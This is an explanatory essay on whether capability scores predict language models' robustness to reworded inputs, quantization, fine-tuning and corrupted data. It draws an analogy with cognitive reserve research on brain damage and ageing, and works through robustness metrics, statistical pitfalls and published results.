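# Whether capability measures predict a model's robustness to fine-tuning and data corruption

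## Capability, robustness and how each is measured

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Developers usually summarize a model's capability as a number, such as a test score, a place on an index, or the model's size. The number describes the model under the conditions in which it was tested, and those conditions rarely last. Users phrase requests badly, companies train the model further on their own documents, engineers compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and some of the text it learns from is wrong or deliberately planted. Robustness is how well a model's behaviour holds up under changes like these.

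If capability scores predicted robustness, developers could skip a lot of expensive testing. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested each of ten models on 300 deliberately corrupted tasks from each of two benchmarks, to see how AI agents (models that use software tools over many steps) cope with missing or false information. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, think this general kind of robustness testing "may deserve reduced emphasis", because robustness tends to accompany good performance. Xu and colleagues conclude the opposite and advise measuring robustness directly in the setting where the model will work. Both teams have data to support their views, but they disagree less than it seems because they perturbed different things and measured different correlations.

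### Training, loss and benchmarks

A model's learning is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on a huge and varied body of data to produce a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, the developer refines the base model towards the desired abilities and conduct by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good outputs. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Developers fine-tune during post-training, but most of the experiments relevant here involve later fine-tuning, after the model has acquired the behaviour of interest.

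Training lowers a quantity called the loss. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. For a single token, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 2.30 if it gave it one tenth. A lower loss means better predictions. Researchers normally compute the loss on validation text, which they keep out of training.

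A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores are easier to interpret than loss, though the *International AI Safety Report* warns of an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform on such tests and in real use.

### Capability proxies

Loss and benchmark scores are capability proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for a model's general ability. The other common proxies are composite indices, the number of parameters (here meaning weights), the number of training tokens, and training compute. Training compute is the total arithmetic done in training, and it grows with the product of parameters and tokens.

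The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a good example of a composite. It stitches 41 benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from published scores, then fixes the scale by placing the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

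These proxies agree only roughly. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of fully open models, compares a dozen base models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. On its group of mathematics tests, Qwen3 8B scores 67.2, Olmo 3 7B 54.7, Llama 3.1 8B 36.9 and Gaperon 8B 16.9, so parameter count is a very weak guide to capability within this group. A single benchmark group is also unreliable, because rankings can change between groups. On open question-answering, Olmo 3 7B scores slightly higher than Qwen3 8B, 72.5 to 71.1. Models of similar capability can also differ widely in training tokens. The Olmo team puts its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model close to the Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on roughly a sixth as many tokens. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, accepts parameter count, compute or a capability score as a proxy within one family of models,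 but calls parameter count alone ambiguous, since the most efficient way to use extra compute is to increase parameters and tokens together.

Pretraining loss seems to be a better measure of capability, at least among models trained on the same data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plotted test results against validation loss for models of several sizes and several ways of stretching the training data, and all the runs fell on a single curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose work *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) relies on, found that models with equal loss have equal capability even when their size, architecture and settings differ, as long as the pretraining data are the same. The match is looser when the data differ. In *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), two series of models with the same architecture and compute but different mixes of text scored differently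 on several tests, as did open models with the same validation loss.

Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to downstream results even when models differ in only one setting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared five groups of models. Models in each group had the same family, size and token count, and differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. Lower pretraining loss usually went with better downstream results. But in three of the groups, models with similar loss had different downstream results, and in three groups a model with lower loss did worse downstream. Findings like these have led some researchers to consider other predictors. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) lists the curvature of the loss around the trained weights as one alternative.

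### Perturbations

A perturbation is any change that someone makes to a model's inputs, training data or weights before measuring its behaviour again. The experiments on language models use four kinds.

- Altered inputs leave the model alone and change what it receives: a paraphrase, a typo, an outdated policy document, a false description of a software tool.
- Corrupted training data contain errors or, in data poisoning, harmful examples that somebody has inserted on purpose. Here there is often no "before" score, so researchers need a twin model trained on clean data for comparison.
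- Later fine-tuning changes the weights through ordinary training towards some new goal, and earlier abilities or conduct may fade as a side effect. Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities forgetting.
- Direct weight changes involve no new goal at all. The experimenter adds random noise to the weights, or quantizes them.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. In the simplest version that *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) describes, the engineer lays a grid of evenly spaced values from the smallest weight in a group to the largest, then rounds each weight to the nearest grid value. Four bits allow 16 values, so if the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.30, the grid values are 0.04 apart and a weight of 0.13 becomes 0.14.

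A model's tolerance of one perturbation is weak evidence of its tolerance of another, even when both act on the weights. Quantization, for example, may do different damage from random noise. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) reports repairing much of the harm from 2-bit quantization with 10,000 training samples, whereas an earlier version of the method needed 90,000 to 120,000 on artificially degraded models. The paper suggests that quantization error is easier to correct because it has more structure.

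### Level, drop and retention

Given a model's scores before and after a perturbation, at least four quantities could count as "robustness". The level is the score after the perturbation. The drop is the score before minus the score after. Retention is how much of an ability or behaviour remains, usually expressed as the score after divided by the score before. Xu and colleagues report the proportion of the score lost, so that models with low initial scores don't look robust merely because they had little to lose.

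The fourth quantity, the proportion retained above chance, is the score after the perturbation divided by the score before it, with both scores corrected for guessing. On a test with four choices per question, guessing earns 25% on average. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, corrects for this by converting a four-choice score *s* to (4*s* − 1)/3, which sets guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. *MuseBench* (2026) uses the general form, (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *c* is the score from guessing.

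An invented example shows how much hangs on the choice. Two models take a four-choice test before and after the same perturbation.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 80 | 40 |
| Score after (level) | 68 | 35 |
| Drop | 12 points | 5 points |
| Proportion retained | 85% | 87.5% |
| Proportion retained above chance | 43/55 = 78% | 10/15 = 67% |

Model B loses fewer points than Model A and keeps a larger share of its raw score. But only 15 of its original 40 points were above what guessing would earn, and it lost a third of those. Model A lost less than a quarter of its above-chance score and remains far better at the test. Someone who wants to deploy a model cares mostly about its score after the damage, but testing whether capability protects against damage requires the proportion of the above-chance score that remains, or a similar measure.

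In real results, too, a more capable model can be less robust. On APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, Xu and colleagues found that Kimi-K3 fell from 40.0 to 39.0 and GPT-5.6-Sol from 85.5 to 80.6. Kimi-K3 had the smallest proportional loss of all ten models but scored less than half as high as GPT-5.6-Sol. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of sensitivity to rewording, sensibly reports performance and the size of the drop in separate columns.

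Chance correction magnifies noise when scores are close to chance. If model B had scored 37 afterwards instead of 35, it would have retained 80% of its above-chance score and beaten model A. On a test of 400 questions, a two-point difference is within ordinary sampling error. Kurtić and colleagues found this problem on a leaderboard that subtracts the guessing score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smallest Llama 3.1 model scored 3.7 at full precision and 5.7 after 8-bit quantization, which would be a retention of 154%. They treat such figures as unreliable and look separately at tests where the original model scored above 40.

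Some behaviours, such as refusing dangerous requests, have no guessing level, so the plain proportion has to be used for them. High retention is a sign of robustness, but it is undesirable when the behaviour is a hidden flaw that a developer wants to train away.

### What a correlation compares

Whether retention rises with capability in a plot of many models depends on what each point represents.

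If the points are models from different developers, the correlation shows a buyer whether higher-scoring products hold up better. Xu and colleagues compared ten models from seven providers, using another composite index as the proxy for capability. The more capable models lost somewhat less of their scores, but the link was weak and not statistically significant. With only ten models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual significance threshold, so the study could have missed a moderate link. The index was nearly useless for choosing between two particular models, though. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one index point apart, but Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6% on APEX-Agents.

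Comparing models from a single family, meaning one developer's design at several sizes, can help show whether making a model bigger would make it more robust, because the results don't reflect differences between developers. However, these comparisons usually include few models. Canale, who surveyed published trends for a range of safety risks, notes that most comparisons involve two to five sizes. In the trends he collects, some risks increase with size and others decrease.

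Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured robustness as consistency, the share of questions on which a model gives equivalent answers under all 24 variations of wording and settings. They plotted one point for each model on each dataset, using nine models and six datasets that ranged from easy film-review classification to graduate-level science. Performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. Much of that variation comes from the datasets, so the correlation mainly shows that models are consistent on tasks they do well on. That's useful to know before deploying a model on an easy task, but it doesn't mean that the better of two models on the same task will be more consistent by any predictable amount. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other, but their consistency was 78% and 56% respectively.

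Scoring scales can also create a spurious correlation. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark distinguishes models poorly when they all score near 0% or 100%. The effect can be calculated from Epoch's formula, for example for a perturbation that lowers every model's capability by exactly five index points, measured on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21.

| Index before → after | Expected score before → after | Drop | Proportion retained |
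|---|---|---|---|
| 165 → 160 | 98% → 95% | 3 points | 97% |
| 150 → 145 | 72% → 48% | 24 points | 67% |
| 125 → 120 | 1.4% → 0.5% | 1 point | about a third |

The underlying damage is identical in all three rows. The strongest and weakest models both look robust when judged by the drop, because of the scale's ceiling and floor. More capable models look more robust when judged by the proportion retained. A study that used only the proportion could report a positive correlation between capability and robustness that comes entirely from the shape of the scale, and one that used only the drop could miss a real correlation or find a negative one.

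Differences in training recipe are harder to correct for by calculation. *Towards Green AI* (2026) reports that larger and more capable models, such as Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, withstand 4-bit quantization better than the smaller Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct, and attributes this to the spare capacity of their extra parameters. That may be right, but the three models come from different companies and differ in training data and post-training, any of which could be responsible. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to suspect these differences. Among models of about 7 billion parameters under the same quantization method, it found that Mistral-7B barely changed while Orca2-7B deteriorated badly, a gap that size cannot explain.

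## Cognitive reserve in people with brain damage

The idea that ability protects against damage comes from research on people, much of which started with a puzzle about dementia. Alzheimer's disease leaves traces in the brain that pathologists can count after death, chiefly plaques (clumps of a protein called amyloid-β) and tangles (twisted threads of another protein inside nerve cells). On average, people with more plaques had been more impaired while alive, but some people whose brains were full of plaques had kept their memory and intelligence.

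Robert Katzman and colleagues made the best-known early observation of cognitive reserve in 1988. They examined the brains of 137 older people from a nursing facility and found plaques in some residents who had stayed mentally intact. *Relationship between lifestyle proxies of cognitive reserve and cortical regions* treats this study as the start of reserve theory. *Neuroglia in cognitive reserve* (Verkhratsky and Zorec, 2024) cites a study of people aged 70 to 103 in which about a third of those who had tested as unimpaired before death met the full post-mortem criteria for Alzheimer's disease.

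The Dutch 100-plus Study recruited only centenarians who were still cognitively healthy. De Rooij (2022), in *Are Brain and Cognitive Reserve Shaped by Early Life Circumstances?*, reports that their brains contained varying amounts of plaques and tangles, which did not correlate with how well the centenarians performed or how fast they declined. The lack of a correlation is not very surprising given this selection, but the study does show that some people can live with a good deal of pathology.

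### Brain reserve, cognitive reserve and brain maintenance

Researchers explained these cases by supposing that people differ in reserve. De Rooij quotes the early definition of reserve as the brain's ability to buffer the changes of normal ageing and to cope with pathological damage. Buffering means that the damage happens but has less effect on what the person can do. Researchers have since divided reserve into separate concepts.

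Brain reserve is physical. A person with a larger brain, or more neurons and connections, can lose more before reaching the threshold at which symptoms appear. Verkhratsky and Zorec call this a passive principle because the brain does nothing in particular to protect itself. Researchers usually measure brain reserve by the volume of the skull's interior, which reflects the largest size the brain ever reached. De Rooij cites studies that link a smaller volume to a higher risk of dementia and an earlier onset of Alzheimer's disease.

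People with more cognitive reserve process tasks more efficiently, or switch to another strategy or network when the usual one fails, so they perform better than others with the same amount of brain damage. Researchers can't measure cognitive reserve directly, so they estimate it from education, IQ, occupation and leisure activities.

Brain maintenance means having less damage in the first place, thanks to genes or a healthy life, whereas cognitive reserve means tolerating damage better. If two 85-year-olds have equally good memories, the one with good maintenance has a brain that still looks young, while the one with high cognitive reserve has a damaged brain. *Cognitive Reserve in Model Systems for Mechanistic Discovery* suggests a similar check for laboratory animals. If maintenance explains why some old animals perform well, they should resemble young ones biologically. If cognitive reserve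 explains it, they may differ from young animals more than impaired old animals do, because their brains have responded to ageing.

However, *Leisure Activities* (Rizzuti, Berretta and colleagues, 2026) points out that many papers use "cognitive reserve" as an umbrella term for all of these concepts.

### Education, occupation and the risk of dementia

Yaakov Stern, the neuropsychologist most closely associated with the theory, followed autopsy work with studies of living people. In 1994, he and his colleagues found that people with more education and higher-status occupations were less likely to develop dementia. *Contribution of education, occupation and cognitively stimulating activities* calls this result classical.

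Many later studies have confirmed the link. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues, 2020) describes a large review that pooled surveys of existing and new cases separately. Less educated people were 2.6 times as likely to have dementia and 1.9 times as likely to develop it. De Rooij cites a meta-analysis of 15 cohorts in which each additional year of education was associated with a 7% lower risk. She also cites an analysis of 29,000 people that combined education, occupation, earlier IQ and stimulating leisure activities into one measure of reserve. People with high reserve were half as likely to develop dementia over seven years.

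These strong associations are weak evidence of buffering, because the risk of diagnosis depends on both a person's starting level and how much ability they lose. Doctors diagnose dementia when a person's thinking has declined so far that it interferes with daily life. Somebody who starts well above that threshold will take longer to reach it even if they lose ability as fast as everyone else.

### Head wounds and strokes

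A better study would use people whose ability was measured before the damage and whose damage happened on a known date. Soldiers with head wounds nearly meet both conditions. The American military gives recruits the Armed Forces Qualification Test, whose results correlate highly with intelligence, so many men wounded in Vietnam had a score from before their injury. Their wounds also suited research. *Lesion Mapping the Four-Factor Structure of Emotional Intelligence* reports that most came from low-velocity fragments that damaged fairly confined areas, and that far more of the men survived than in earlier wars because helicopters brought them to surgical teams within hours.

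Military doctors registered about 2,000 head-injured men between 1967 and 1970. *BDNF Polymorphism Predicts General Intelligence after Penetrating Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that researchers later traced about 520 of them and recruited 85 matched, uninjured volunteers for a full inpatient evaluation. A smaller group took the qualification test again between 2008 and 2012, about 40 to 45 years after the men were wounded. *Attachment style and its impact on connection to God*, which studied this group for a different purpose, reports the average scores.

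| | Before injury | 40–45 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Men with penetrating head wounds | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| Men without head wounds | 71.6 | 73.0 |

The two groups did not differ reliably at the start but differed clearly at the end. The wounded men had lost about nine points, while the others had gained about one. (The figures are approximate, because some men had only one of the two scores.)

Testing men before and after a brain wound is the closest human equivalent of testing a model, damaging it and testing it again. However, comparing wounded men with unwounded men measures how much the wound lowers scores, while reserve is about who loses less. To test for reserve, researchers have to compare the losses of wounded men who had high scores beforehand with the losses of those who had low ones, allowing for the size and place of the wound. Showing that the earlier score predicts the later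 one isn't enough, because it would do so even if every man lost nine points.

*Static and Dynamic Factors Promoting Resilience following Traumatic Brain Injury* offers some support for a real protective effect. In the studies it reviews, people with higher ability before a head injury were more likely to return to or near their own earlier level, and had fewer lasting deficits. Recovery to one's own baseline is much better evidence of protection than a high score after the injury. But most of this research is on children, whose abilities are still developing, so it may not carry over to adults.

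Stroke patients show a similar pattern, though education and occupation are cruder proxies for cognitive reserve. Guo, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Risk factors and predictive markers of post-stroke cognitive decline*, summarize a Korean study that followed stroke patients for 30 months. Patients with more education or higher-status occupations had better cognition straight after the stroke and throughout the follow-up, and they recovered faster. The initial gap may well have existed before the stroke. The faster recovery is stronger evidence for reserve, although better-educated patients may also have had better care.

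### Do abler people decline more slowly?

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary ageing, where researchers have long disagreed about whether abler people lose less ability as they age. The psychologist Timothy Salthouse named the two views. Under differential preservation, abler people lose less, so the gap between them and others widens. Under preserved differentiation, everybody loses ability at about the same rate, so the gap from early adulthood persists. Abler people score higher in old age under either view, so researchers need to test the same people repeatedly, not just once, to tell which view is right.

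Lövdén and colleagues reviewed this research for education, and their conclusion amounts to preserved differentiation. They found a substantial link with level. Among people over 60, five extra years of education went with scores 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations higher, or roughly 3 to 6 IQ points. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores spread across a population, and equals 15 points on the IQ scale.)

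The link with decline was tiny. One of the largest projects they describe combined 14 long-term studies from 12 countries, with 42,170 people. Each additional year of education went with slightly slower decline in processing speed and slightly faster decline in language, by 0.008 standard deviations per decade in both cases, and with no reliable difference in memory or in planning and control. A meta-analysis put the benefit for general intelligence at 0.002 standard deviations per decade for each year of education, which was not statistically significant. If that figure is right, five more years of education would save someone

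0.002 × 5 years × 2 decades = 0.02 standard deviations

between the ages of 60 and 80. Memory falls by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations per decade over the same period. Even the top of the margin of error gives a saving of only 0.05.

Education differs from ability, but Lövdén and colleagues report that earlier cognitive scores also have small and inconsistent links with later decline.

Decline is hard to measure, so noise could hide a real effect, and the usual predictors do explain far less of the variation in decline than in level (16% against 81% in one study). Lövdén and colleagues reply that different abilities tend to decline together within the same person, with about two thirds of the variation in decline common to all of them, which would be unlikely if the measurements were mostly noise. *Education Does Not Affect Cognitive Decline in Aging* (Berggren, Nilsson and Lövdén, 2018) applied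 a Bayesian test, which can support the absence of an effect as well as its presence, to data from a long-running study called Betula. The results favoured no effect of education on the rate of decline in visuospatial ability, general knowledge or memory for events.

Many earlier studies found that education protects people, and Lövdén and colleagues attribute this partly to the statistical methods used. Researchers often adjusted for people's first score, which in effect compares more and less educated people who started with the same result. Test results depend partly on luck, so if a less educated person ties with a more educated one, the less educated person probably had a good day and the more educated person a bad one. At the next test, both tend to move back towards the average of their own group, so the less educated person seems to have declined faster when neither has really changed.

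Easy tests can also make people look better protected from brain damage than they are. Many studies used the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short screening test on which healthy people often score near the maximum. A very able person can lose considerable ability before their score drops. Benchmarks on which strong models score near the maximum distort comparisons between models in the same way.

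Broche-Pérez, Díaz-Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reserve and adaptive resilience*, cite some contrary evidence from research that followed people until death and then examined their brains. People who had done more mentally stimulating activities over their lives declined more slowly, even after the researchers accounted for common kinds of pathology. Something about how people live may therefore slow their decline. This is a narrower claim than saying that ability itself slows decline, and for ability and education, the evidence from normal ageing seems to fit preserved differentiation better.

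### Faster decline after a diagnosis

Several studies have found that people with more cognitive reserve decline faster once they have dementia, although one would expect them to decline more slowly if reserve buffers damage. In 1999 Stern and colleagues compared yearly memory tests from Alzheimer's patients and healthy people. Among those whose scores were already low at the start, people with more education and higher-status occupations lost memory faster. *Cognitive reserve and its impact on cognitive and functional abilities*, a more recent study of people living with dementia, found that those with higher reserve had better cognition at the start and declined more steeply, but were still ahead after two years. They were therefore more robust when judged by their cognition after two years, but less robust when judged by how much it had dropped.

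According to Stern, people with high reserve keep functioning while the pathology builds up, until their reserve runs out. Their disease is therefore more advanced by the time they are diagnosed, and they decline rapidly.

Lövdén and colleagues think that the same pattern would appear without any buffering. They need only assume that people start from different levels and that decline speeds up with age. An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that two people lose ability along exactly the same curve after the age of 60, so that

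score = starting score − 0.05 × (years since 60)²

and that doctors diagnose dementia when the score reaches 80.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at 60 | 100 | 110 |
| Age at diagnosis | 80 | 84.5 |
| Rate of loss at diagnosis | 2.0 points a year | 2.4 points a year |

Person B is diagnosed four and a half years later and is by then declining about a fifth faster, only because B is older and further down the curve. If both have built up pathology at the same rate, B also has more of it at diagnosis. A head start alone is therefore enough to produce all of these findings, which are often cited as evidence of cognitive reserve.

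Selection adds to the effect. Suppose a study enrols only people diagnosed by the age of 80. It would include person A but not person B. Someone who started at 110 would have to lose ability 1.5 times as fast as A to qualify, so the highly educated people in the study would be declining unusually fast. Epidemiologists call this collider bias, and it can create a link between education and rapid decline among patients even when the population has no such link.

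The findings are mixed. *Effect of cognitive reserve on amnestic mild cognitive impairment* lists studies in which patients with high reserve declined faster than others, more slowly, or at the same rate. Lövdén and colleagues found seven studies on the years before diagnosis. Five reported faster decline among educated people, but the largest, with 1,040 participants, found no difference.

Marmor, Vakil and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Reserve as a Predictor of Age of Onset and Cognitive Decline*, looked back at 642 Alzheimer's patients from a memory clinic and found no overall correlation between reserve and age at diagnosis. Both Stern and his critics expect people with more reserve to be diagnosed later. The result may reflect who goes to clinics more than the disease itself. Lövdén and colleagues warn that education can affect how readily people seek care, and early visits by educated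 patients could cancel out a later onset.

### Confounding and circularity

Critics of reserve theory also complain that its proxies stand for too many things at once and that the evidence is limited. *Mechanisms and Impact of Cognitive Reserve in Normal Aging and Alzheimer's Disease* notes that people from wealthier backgrounds tend to get more education, which leads to better jobs and higher incomes. Any of these could affect the brain through diet, medical care or stress. Rizzuti and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of leisure activities and found that most of the evidence was observational or short-term, and that none of the studies had measured reserve directly.

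Changes in school-leaving laws help isolate the effect of education, because they give some people more schooling for reasons unrelated to their talent or their parents' money. Lövdén and colleagues report that such reforms raised later test scores by about 2 IQ points for each additional year of school, so education seems to raise the level of ability. It is less clear whether education also protects against dementia. One reform lengthened primary school from six years to seven and affected 1.3 million people, but it had no reliable effect on their risk of dementia in old age. Lövdén and colleagues suspect that the extra year did too little to change the pupils' later lives. In a separate study of more than 7,000 people, the protective effect of education disappeared once the researchers accounted for the complexity of people's jobs.

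The other complaint is that the theory can become circular. Rizzuti and colleagues explain that researchers usually infer high cognitive reserve when someone performs better than expected given their brain damage. Using reserve to explain that same performance then explains nothing. The unexpected part of the score could equally come from errors in the test or from a kind of damage that nobody measured.

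Broche-Pérez and colleagues deal with this by keeping the outcome apart from its cause. They use "cognitive resilience" for better performance than the damage predicts, and keep "cognitive reserve" for one of the things that might produce it. De Rooij describes a research design that follows the same logic. It needs a measure of damage, a measure of cognition and a third variable, such as education or earlier IQ, that might alter the relationship between them. Written as an equation, with cognition measured after the damage:

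cognition = a − b × damage + c × ability + d × (damage × ability)

Here b is how much damage lowers performance, c is the advantage that abler people have at any amount of damage, and d is buffering. If d is positive, a given amount of damage lowers an abler person's performance less. If d is zero, abler people have the same advantage at every amount of damage, which is called preserved differentiation. The test isn't circular, because researchers can measure ability before the damage occurs, and d can be zero.

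Much of the evidence for reserve bears on c but does not settle d. De Rooij cites a meta-analysis in which people with larger skull volumes had better cognition after the researchers controlled for pathology. This result may show only a head start. Lövdén and colleagues conclude that the findings on education fit brain reserve better than cognitive reserve, because brain reserve is a passive threshold and does not require active buffering.

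### What the analogy predicts for language models

For models, the cognitive reserve hypothesis predicts a positive d, meaning that models with higher capability scores before the damage should lose less of their above-chance performance than other models given the same damage. The research on ageing suggests a more modest prediction, that capable models will score higher after the damage but lose about as much as the others. These predictions should be easier to test in models than in people, because an experimenter can choose the damage, apply it to an exact copy and repeat the experiment as often as needed. Confounding remains a problem because capable models also differ from others in their training data and methods, much as educated people differ from others in wealth and health.

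No published study appears to have tested cognitive reserve in language models directly. The nearest work imitates aphasia, the loss of language that often follows a stroke. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) set between a quarter and all of the weights in a chosen component to zero, then gave the models a language test. A test of reserve needs graded damage like this, but the five models varied little in size, all having about one billion parameters. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) covered a wider range, including models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. It interfered with selected attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words in a text. The intact models answered a median of 8.5 out of 15 short questions correctly, and the damaged ones 4. Restoring all the heads while the model read the prompt brought the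 median back to 8. The lesions were built separately for each model, so comparing the losses of large and small models would not show how well they withstand equal damage.

The analogy with brain damage may not hold for fine-tuning. A wound or a plaque destroys tissue without teaching the brain anything. Random noise and quantization are reasonably similar, since they disturb a model's weights without training it toward a new goal. But fine-tuning is a form of learning, and more able people usually learn faster. A more capable model might therefore pick up new behaviour faster and lose its old behaviour sooner, which is the opposite of what cognitive reserve predicts.

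*Cognitive Reserve in Model Systems for Mechanistic Discovery* describes cognitive reserve as a response that ageing or pathology often triggers, in which the brain changes its connections or compensates in other ways. A stroke patient keeps learning for months, whereas a quantized model doesn't change unless an engineer retrains it, so whatever protects the model must already be in its weights. That protection looks more like brain reserve, with parameter count in place of brain size.

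The parallel between education and pretraining is even weaker. More schooling may do little to slow people's cognitive decline, but it doesn't seem to make their brains more fragile, whereas some models become easier to damage with more pretraining.

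## Consistency under reworded and corrupted inputs

Altered inputs are the easiest perturbations to study, and most of them don't change the right answer. For example, a typo in a request to judge whether a film review is positive should not change the model's reply. The strongest evidence that performance predicts robustness comes from studies of this kind of perturbation.

### Consistency and mastery of a task

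Ashury-Tahan and colleagues asked nine models 100 questions from each of their six datasets, using 24 versions of each question. The versions combined two wordings of the prompt, two or four worked examples, two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word) and three noise conditions. The noise conditions left the prompt unchanged, surrounded it with a string of random characters, or replaced every space with another character, such as a tab.

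A question counts as consistent only if all 24 answers are equivalent. The answers don't have to be correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 24 times is fully consistent on that question.

In a linear fit, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. The slope was 1.05, so a performance score 10 points higher went with consistency about 10.5 points higher.

Some of this relationship is simple arithmetic, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated a random baseline to show how much. Suppose that a model is right 96% of the time and that its errors fall at random across the 24 versions. The chance that it gets a given question right every time is

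0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38

so it would be consistent on about 38% of questions. At 80% accuracy the figure is below 1%. Consistency would therefore rise steeply near the top of the scale even if mistakes were pure chance.

Real models were much more consistent than the baseline predicts. On IMDB, the film-review dataset, all nine scored between 95% and 97%. The baseline predicts consistency of 33% to 54% there, but the models achieved 81% to 94%. On BoolQ, the yes/no reading questions, they beat the baseline by 63 points on average.

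However, the baseline is easy to beat because it treats every question as equally hard. A model that correctly answers 92 out of 100 yes/no questions in any wording, and answers the other eight at random, would also score 96% on average, but it would be consistent on 92% of questions. The IMDB results are similar. They show that a model's errors cluster on particular questions, which fits the researchers' view that an easy question stays easy in any wording.

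Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that their result is about mastery of a task more than general ability. Scores varied far more between datasets than between models. The average score was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, while the nine models were within two points of each other on IMDB and within six on BoolQ.

Models can still differ a good deal in consistency on a single task. The two gpt-oss models had nearly equal scores on BoolQ but very different consistency. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, their scores were six points apart and their consistency differed by 40%. The study covered only open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and mild changes to prompts, and the researchers caution against extending the findings to deliberate attacks or tool use.

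### Comparing models on the same tasks

The ToRR table benchmark offers better evidence on whether more capable models are more consistent. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on ten datasets of questions about tables. They used five versions of each table, the original and four with changes such as shuffled rows. They presented each version in seven formats, such as JSON and HTML, for a total of 35 presentations per table. Their robustness score is 1 minus the gap between a model's best and worst scores on the same question, averaged over questions.

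Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness on ToRR. The correlation is the same when each of the 14 models is counted once, using its overall scores. Every model faced the same tasks, so this second correlation can't come from mixing easy datasets with hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.50 for performance and 0.70 for robustness, while Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.35 and 0.49. This supports a link between ability and robustness, at least within table reasoning, but *The Mighty ToRR* describes all the models as brittle. A robustness of 0.70 means that a model's scores on the best and worst layouts of the same question differed by 0.30 on average.

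The link is much less dependable within single datasets. Across the 14 models, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.98 on WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, but about −0.1 on FinQA, which uses financial reports. Llama 3.1 8B is largely responsible for the difference. It scored only 0.04 on FinQA but had the highest robustness, 0.63, because a model that nearly always fails has little room to vary. Without it, the FinQA correlation is about 0.6.

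Any measure that counts consistent failure as robustness will give high scores to models that almost always fail as well as to those that almost always succeed. The same relationship between capability and robustness could therefore produce a positive correlation on an easy dataset and a correlation near zero on a hard one.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) avoided part of the problem by counting the questions a model gets right in every wording. They tested 13 models on four benchmarks, two factual and two mathematical. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. Human annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases. The researchers also removed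 the randomness from the models' answers, so that differences between answers came from the wording.

On all four benchmarks, models with higher ordinary accuracy also had a larger share of questions that they answered correctly in every wording. This share was always lower than ordinary accuracy, and the gap was widest for models with middling accuracy.

The results for Qwen 3, one model family at six sizes, show why the kind of robustness measured matters. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and SimpleQA short factual questions. A question has conflicting results if the model gets different grades for different wordings of it.

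| Qwen 3 size (parameters) | GSM8K, original wording → average over all wordings | Proportion retained | GSM8K questions with conflicting results | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 62.7% → 58.3% | 93% | 48% | 0.0% | 8% |
| 1.7 billion | 83.1% → 77.4% | 93% | 32% | 1.1% | 47% |
| 4 billion | 90.8% → 85.6% | 94% | 23% | 1.7% | 43% |
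| 8 billion | 93.2% → 87.0% | 93% | 21% | 3.0% | 36% |
| 14 billion | 94.6% → 89.0% | 94% | 17% | 5.0% | 38% |
| 32 billion | 94.2% → 88.9% | 94% | 16% | 4.2% | 35% |

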